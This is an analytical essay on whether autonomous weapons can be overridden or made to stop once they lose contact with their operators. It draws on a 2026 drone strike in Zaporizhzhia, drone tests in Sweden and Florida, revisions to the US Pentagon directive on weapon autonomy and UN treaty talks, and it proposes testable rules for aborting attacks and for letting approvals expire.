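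In 2012, US policy set a limit for weapons that lose communications: they may continue only against a target a human has already chosen. Under this rule, a human still chooses the target, but nobody can check that the weapon is still tracking it. If the track jumps to another object after the link fails, the weapon attacks something nobody chose, while its software still treats the approval as valid. Designers can reduce this risk by making the weapon abort whenever the track breaks or becomes doubtful. Oktenli's rule that permissions should return slowly would stop it from resuming the attack after briefly detecting a similar object. Neither safeguard works if the software doesn't detect that the track has jumped.

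If the weapon may choose a new target, its software can drop the object that the operator marked and attack another that fits its categories. The designers intended this, so the switch hardly counts as a fault. Any recognition error can then lead to an attack. The operator's original choice does not protect anyone near the second object, because the operator may never have seen it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

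On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, struck a building beside it and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A New York Times investigation published seven weeks later, based largely on Ukrainian findings, concluded that no person had been steering the drone. Operators had directed it to that petrol station, and software was to select the exact target on arrival, according to The Insider's summary, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round the building and did not reach them.

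Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting. It was a Molniya, and drones of this type that had struck the city carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts found pictures of the terrain on one unencrypted computer, along with code showing which objects the software had learned to attack.

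The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could call off the attack, but they don't prove that software chose the target. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone can also follow a programmed route to a fixed point. The code is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting, but it reached the public through Ukrainian officials and experts, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed such targeting. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

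According to The Insider, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said it would be the first if the findings were confirmed, and this more cautious version fits the evidence better.

If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone normally operated without a link, so its designers left out any way to abort an attack. The drone also does not fit clearly under two of the rules above. People chose the petrol station and software chose the object within it, so whether a human selected the target depends on whether "the target" means the station or the tank. An army that defines its targets broadly enough could claim to attack only targets that people have chosen and still leave the final choice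 to software.

The deaths are weaker evidence about target recognition than the headlines imply, because the drone hit a wall and its software may have identified the tanks correctly. A pilot with a live picture might have flown round the building and hit the station, perhaps killing more people. Much of the responsibility lies with whoever decided to send a weapon at a petrol station, but the design removed any chance of seeing who was there. Rzeczpospolita puts the city between 10 and 20 km from the front line. At an assumed 30 m/s, a 15 km flight takes more than eight minutes, so a driver who stopped for fuel during the flight would not have been there when the drone took off.

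Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Meduza, Ukraine is also testing software in Russian-annexed Crimea that selects targets independently, and nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August.

### The standby pilot in Sweden

A Swedish test in January 2026 used a similar division of labour, but with a pilot standing by throughout. The weapon came from a BAE Systems Bofors programme for low-cost loitering munitions, and a Swedish company, Scaleout Systems, supplied the software. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. The drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The pilot never took over, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and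 struck it*.

Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 s and completed the mission in under 320 s. That left up to two minutes to approach the vehicle and drop the explosive, far more than the 12 s the operator needed in the original ship example. Because the drone dropped its explosive rather than diving, the last moment to abort was the release.

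The report also says that the mission needed no communication, which supports Scaleout's claim that the system can withstand jamming. But TechRadar says that the drone stayed connected throughout. Although the software apparently did not use the link, nobody cut it, so the test did not show how the drone would behave if it lost contact during an attack. It also did not show whether the pilot could have taken over in time, because the pilot never took over. The X-62A's handover went untested for the same reason, since its safety pilots never took control.

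Scaleout did cut a link in a later demonstration, which Tom's Hardware also describes. A computer in a laboratory in Uppsala kept recognising objects at full speed while offline, recorded the results, and sent them when the connection returned. This is evidence that the recognition software doesn't depend on a network. The demonstration involved no attack, so it doesn't show whether the software would stop one when it should.

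In a test in Florida the same month, a person chose the targets. According to the drone software company Auterion, one operator assigned three drones their objectives and authorised their attacks, and the drones hit three separate targets at the same time (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*). If the company's account is accurate, a small crew can attack several targets at once without letting software decide what to attack.

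### Continue or stop

The military argument for continuing an attack after the link is lost is that an enemy could otherwise create a safe zone by jamming, an objection Oktenli tried to answer. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of attacks that jamming currently defeats, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that jamming breaks the link in 70 of every 100 attacks, and that 50% of attacks with a working link hit their target, compared with 40% of those that continue without one. Weapons that abort when they lose the link would then hit 15 targets per 100 launches, while weapons that continue against the chosen target would hit 43.

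Each extra launch can lead to deaths on the crew's own side. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, as an elite Russian drone unit hunted them behind the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The 70% figure comes from an opinion article and covers one brigade's worst week, so it doesn't represent the whole front, but it explains why Ukrainian commanders don't regard autonomy as a luxury. But Ukraine's more immediate goal is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect them while keeping a person in control, as long as the link holds.

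If the munition carries on without a link, however, nobody can correct a mistake. Suppose that the track jumps in 3% of attacks and that an operator with a live picture catches two jumps out of three. In the same 100 launches, the abort rule leads to 0.3 strikes on an object nobody chose, and the rule of continuing leads to 2.4. By continuing, the army gains 28 hits but also strikes the wrong object about two more times. Along a trench line, that object may be another military vehicle or an empty patch of ground, but in a town it may be a family car.

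A drone that tracks its target perfectly still needs an operator who can call it off. The NZ Herald describes a Ukrainian test in which an unarmed drone chased a man named Babenko on a motorcycle. It tracked him so well that he could not outrun it, and the chase ended when his colleagues disengaged the tracking. If the link had broken and the abort button had stopped working, they could not have called off the drone, however well it tracked him.

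People can also stop being targets by surrendering. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian who had seen only drones on the battlefield and met Ukrainian soldiers only when he surrendered. A soldier who raises his hands in front of a drone relies on someone watching the video. If his own side's jamming has cut the link, the only person who could accept his surrender can't see him. A city that jams drones to protect its residents faces the same problem when the drones are built to continue without a link.

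Jamming justifies less autonomy than advocates of autonomy sometimes claim. A weapon that can finish an attack on the vehicle its operator chose already overcomes jamming in the final approach. Letting the software choose a new target also lets the weapon find things the operator never saw, which may be valuable to an army but needs its own justification. The case for letting software choose targets is strongest for interceptors that attack other drones in the air, where there are few civilians and a missed drone may kill people below. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor needs no human approval for each engagement.

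Whether a munition should continue an attack on a ground target after losing its link depends largely on how old the approval is. If the link fails 3 s before impact, aborting is hardly possible anyway, and an operator could not have reacted to anything new. If the weapon has flown without a link for eight minutes, the target area may have filled with people since the approval. An expiry time for approvals, which the Department of Defense guide recommends, would allow the first attack and prevent the second. The expiry time is hard to set because a stronger jammer breaks the link farther from the target. If the link breaks 3 km away, the munition in the example needs 30 s to reach the target, and a person on foot can run 150 m in that time.

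## What rules require of override and fallback

In 2012 the Pentagon issued a limit on what weapons may do when they lose contact with their operators, as part of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version leaves that limit out, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules for more than ten years but have not agreed on any binding ones.

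A rule about overrides is of little use unless someone can check whether a weapon complies with it. A tester can cut a radio link and record what the weapon does next, but can't measure whether an operator exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment until someone defines "appropriate".

### The sentence that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, a drone that attacks the vehicle its operator marked is semi-autonomous, even if it loses contact with its operator on the way.

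The 2012 text also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage a target that no authorised operator had selected. A tester could check this by choosing a truck as the target, cutting the link and driving a second truck across the weapon's path. The weapon would fail the test if it switched to the second truck. The tester could repeat the trial with a link that delivers only one picture in ten, because an operator with a poor link may not notice the switch.

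The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains no such sentence, but this changes less than it might seem to. The 2012 rule allowed exceptions if three senior officials approved the weapon. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone built to pick new ground targets when jammed has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval.

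But the new condition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If a drone's track accidentally jumps to the wrong truck, that counts as a failure. The department requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and its list of causes includes jamming and degraded communications. It defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging. A tester who could once have failed the weapon for switching targets a single time now needs to know how many switches are acceptable, and the directive does not give a number.

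Officials do not seem to have explained the omission in public. One official, speaking on background, called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates the changes he considered most significant and does not mention this one. The 2023 drafters may have thought that the new condition on modes made the sentence redundant. The same limit appears in the department's 2021 safety guide, but only as a recommendation, which is easier to set aside than a requirement.

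### Limits of time and place

The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other factors that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version had the same rule for time only. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

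A weapon that has lost its link can't receive input, so it has to stop when it reaches a limit, but the rule lets it continue until then. Suppose officials have approved an autonomous munition to search a district for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after five. It may keep choosing and attacking targets for another 25 minutes, with nobody able to call it off. If the commander had set a limit of six minutes, it would have one minute left. The protection therefore depends mostly on whoever sets the limit.

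This is the easiest of the directive's fallback rules to test. The tester sets a time limit and a boundary, cuts the link, and records where and when the weapon attacks. A good test would also jam satellite navigation, since jamming often affects both it and the link, and the weapon needs an accurate position to stay inside the boundary. If a munition flies at 30 m/s for 25 minutes and its position error grows by 1% of the distance flown, the error will reach 450 metres. Its software would have to keep it at least that far inside the boundary to ensure it didn't cross.

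Someone has to turn the commander's intentions into numbers before any such test. The rule also limits only where and when a weapon attacks, so a munition sent to the right petrol station at the right time could comply and still kill a driver who had stopped for fuel.

### What the operator sees and can switch off

The department requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The 2023 text adds, as an example, that the interface should clearly show what the operator needs to do and what the system will do. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

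The added example might have helped the Patriot tactical director who, in 2003, ordered launchers to ready without realising that the battery would then fire. He could have learned this from a display showing what would happen next. Testers can recreate the situation, with launchers on standby and the battery in automatic mode, and ask trained operators to predict the effect of the order. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% get it wrong, they need about 300 trials without a mistake. The directive sets no error rate, so a manufacturer could claim success after ten such trials.

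Status displays can also be wrong. On the South African gun at Lohatla, the lever that selected manual mode had probably lost its connection to the gearbox. A tester who watches only the display would miss such a fault, so testers have to break the connection on purpose and compare the display with what the gun does.

The department requires clear procedures for switching a weapon off, and its AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither provision sets a time limit or requires a shutdown pathway separate from the targeting computer. A weapon could therefore meet the requirement for clear procedures even if a test found that operators need 16 seconds to stop it and have only 13.

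### Supervised weapons with nobody nearby

The Department of Defense directive comes closest to setting a time limit in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which requires that operators be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. The wording has hardly changed since 2012.

To test this, somebody must first decide how much damage is unacceptable. If firing even one missile at a friendly jet is unacceptable, the operator must be able to prevent the launch or abort the missile in flight, and the ability to stop a second missile is irrelevant. By that standard, a battery in automatic mode would pass only if testers showed that an ordinary crew could recognise the mistake and abort before impact.

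The definition also determines how closely officials examine a weapon. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people, don't need senior review. Developers still have to test them, and since 2023 officials have had to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. But if a weapon counts as supervised even though its operator has too little time to intervene, the three senior officials who might have asked about that time will normally not review it.

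In 2012 this exemption covered only the defence of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version also covers networked weapons located elsewhere and those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that people no longer have to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. He also notes that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is not limited to defence against sudden or massed attacks.

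Physical access did not help in the Patriot or Lohatla cases, but it would matter in a malfunction that lasts for minutes, like the one in which a drone boat capsized its towboat. If the nearest technician is 10 km from a remote gun, the drive takes ten minutes at 60 km/h, so the only practical way for the operator to override the gun is through the link.

Two of the department's definitions together seem to set a strict standard for that link. Operators must be able to terminate engagements even during a weapon system failure, and "failure" includes jamming and degraded communications. On this reading, a remote gun that keeps firing by itself after losing contact with its supervisor does not qualify as operator-supervised. To qualify, it would need a second command path or a rule to hold fire when the link fails, which a tester could check in an afternoon by disconnecting the cable.

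Commanders would have good reason to oppose this reading, because an enemy could then stop a defensive gun from firing by jamming its link. The directive does not settle this conflict, though its 2012 version settled it only indirectly, by keeping people close to the weapon.

### Testing every way of failing

The department's testing rules use two terms that fit fallback modes well. An *operating state*, such as degraded mode, describes the weapon's status. A *state transition matrix* describes its ability to pass from one state to another, as happens in a handover.

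The number of combinations to test grows quickly. If a weapon's link, navigation and camera can each be working or failed, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states and 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions. Three hundred trials of each transition would take 16,800 runs, or more than two years at 20 runs a day. Simulation can cover many of these runs. Testers could also concentrate on the transitions that jamming makes likely, such as losing the link and navigation together, but they have to justify leaving out the others.

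The 2012 directive required tests of every new or revised operating state that resulted from changing a weapon after its initial operational testing. Under the 2023 text, these tests take place as the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. This flexibility is sensible when software changes every few weeks, and Scharre calls the greater freedom over software test methods important for the same reason. But it makes the testing depend on how many people that office has. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

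In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Since 2023, any one of the reviewing officials has been able to request a waiver; before then, they had to request it jointly. The waiver does not cover the general design rules, so the weapon would still have to stay within its limits of time and place, but fewer people would check that it did.

### The rewrite and Congress

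Trump's order of 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear whether the sentence on lost communications will return.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and take corrective action. It also requires autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Like the 2023 directive, neither requirement specifies how quickly the corrective action has to work, which a tester would need to know.

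CSIS wants the update to treat software that selects targets and directs forces as a weapon itself. This would matter for overrides because, if such software gives 200 drones a faulty target assignment, an operator who aborts one drone's attack does not stop the other 199. The override would need to reach the software itself, and testing a single drone would not show whether it did.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of rewriting the directive hastily. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or restricted operators' ability to use their judgment. One of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

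Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June, would legally require weapons to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. It would also require them to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still described the final bill as unsettled.

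A tester can easily confirm that a weapon has a manual control, but manual control isn't necessarily a safe state. HMS Broadsword's crew had a manual option but no time to use it, and no one can take manual control of a munition without a link. A stronger provision would require the weapon to reach a specified safe state within a specified time, whether or not a person takes over.

The committee's plan for a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses could be more useful than accident inquiries, which leave out the engagements that crews correctly stop. If the record showed that 30 of 40 attempts to stop a wrongful engagement came too late, designers would have a failure rate, which they now lack. The record would need to include routine successful stops, which crews have little reason to report.

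### What the expert group agreed

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drew up "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told delegates (United Nations). The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

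Much of the late argument concerned which weapons the text covers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On the last day the description used the words "is capable of", and the Dutch chair put on record how the group understood them. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing" and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

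This differs from the US approach to semi-autonomous weapons, which depends partly on intention. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Under the chair's reading, a sentry gun that can fire by itself would fall within the description even if its owner had set it to wait for a human. Capability is also easier to check than intention, provided the inspector can access the software.

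The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they determine the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A weapon that is given a category and decides which objects in it to attack falls within the description. The 2023 US directive makes nearly the same distinction, since a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not. The propane tanks at one petrol station would still be open to argument, because they are a category but an army could describe them as a particular group in a known place.

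Before the report's adoption, Turkey put a narrow reading of its text on record. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that one paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, permission stored before launch could be enough, and nobody would need to be able to intervene afterwards. In the January discussions, a few participants had wanted a stronger statement that human judgement and control must always remain, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A tester would need to know which reading applies before deciding whether a munition without an antenna passes.

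### The November conference

By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked for formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

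Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, attributes the final breakdown of the treaty talks to Russia. The conference instead asked the experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. They can recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are defensible, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but any of the countries that opposed a treaty in November can still block one.

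The parties want different things from human control. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US delegation said in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That argument has some merit, since a rule written for a ship's gun would make little sense for a border post. But testers have nothing to measure against until someone sets a figure for each weapon.

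Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over weapons. "Meaningful" is as hard to test as "appropriate", but the campaign's phrase at least excludes an operator who approves whatever the machine recommends. Testers could hide a few obviously wrong recommendations among the correct ones and count how many the operator rejects.

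The Red Cross relies less on the operator. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and artillery, rather than a house that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. To check compliance with the ban on targeting people, a tester could put heated dummies in front of the sensors and see whether the weapon attacks them, without judging anyone's state of mind. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because someone would have to decide how much variation in behaviour is too much.

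### Who answers for a wrong override

Most of these rules also make someone accountable. According to Small Wars Journal, commanders at every level remain personally accountable under Trump's memorandum. The Senate committee wants commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

An operator can make a fatal mistake by wrongly stopping an engagement or wrongly letting one continue. There is a case for holding someone responsible for a wrongful override, since cancelling a ship's defence can kill its crew, just as a software fault can. Having to explain the decision may also encourage operators to train and pay attention. But if investigators examine only overrides, operators will learn that letting the weapon fire is safest for their careers, which would add to automation bias. In the Patriot case, however, the Army's board wanted to reprimand an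 officer for not aborting.

It is fair to hold operators responsible only if they had enough time to decide correctly. In the original ship example, the crew had 13.3 seconds and the machine used 4 of them, which left the operator 9.3. Suppose trained operators' decision times are normally distributed, with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 3. About 82% of them would be too late. Even if earlier detection gave the crew 20 seconds, leaving the operator 16, about 9% would still be too late. Punishing those operators would not make the next ones faster, and it might make them decide before they understood the situation, which would lead to more wrongful overrides.

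In such a case, the decision that mattered came earlier, when someone chose the weapon's mode, approved its interface or assigned one person to watch ten screens. Whoever made that decision is harder to identify than the operator at the console, especially when the situation changes after approval. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 5 m/s, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 km². It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike if they did. An expiry time for the approval would make this clearer. The commander would be responsible for attacks before it expired, and whoever built or fielded the weapon would have to explain any later attack.

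The Senate committee's records of target selection would help investigators, but investigators also need a log of when the alarm sounded, what was on the operator's screen and the last moment an abort could have worked. Testers can measure in advance how long trained operators take to decide when given the same alarm and screen. If most of them need more time than the operator had, investigators should turn to the officials who approved the weapon with that time limit.
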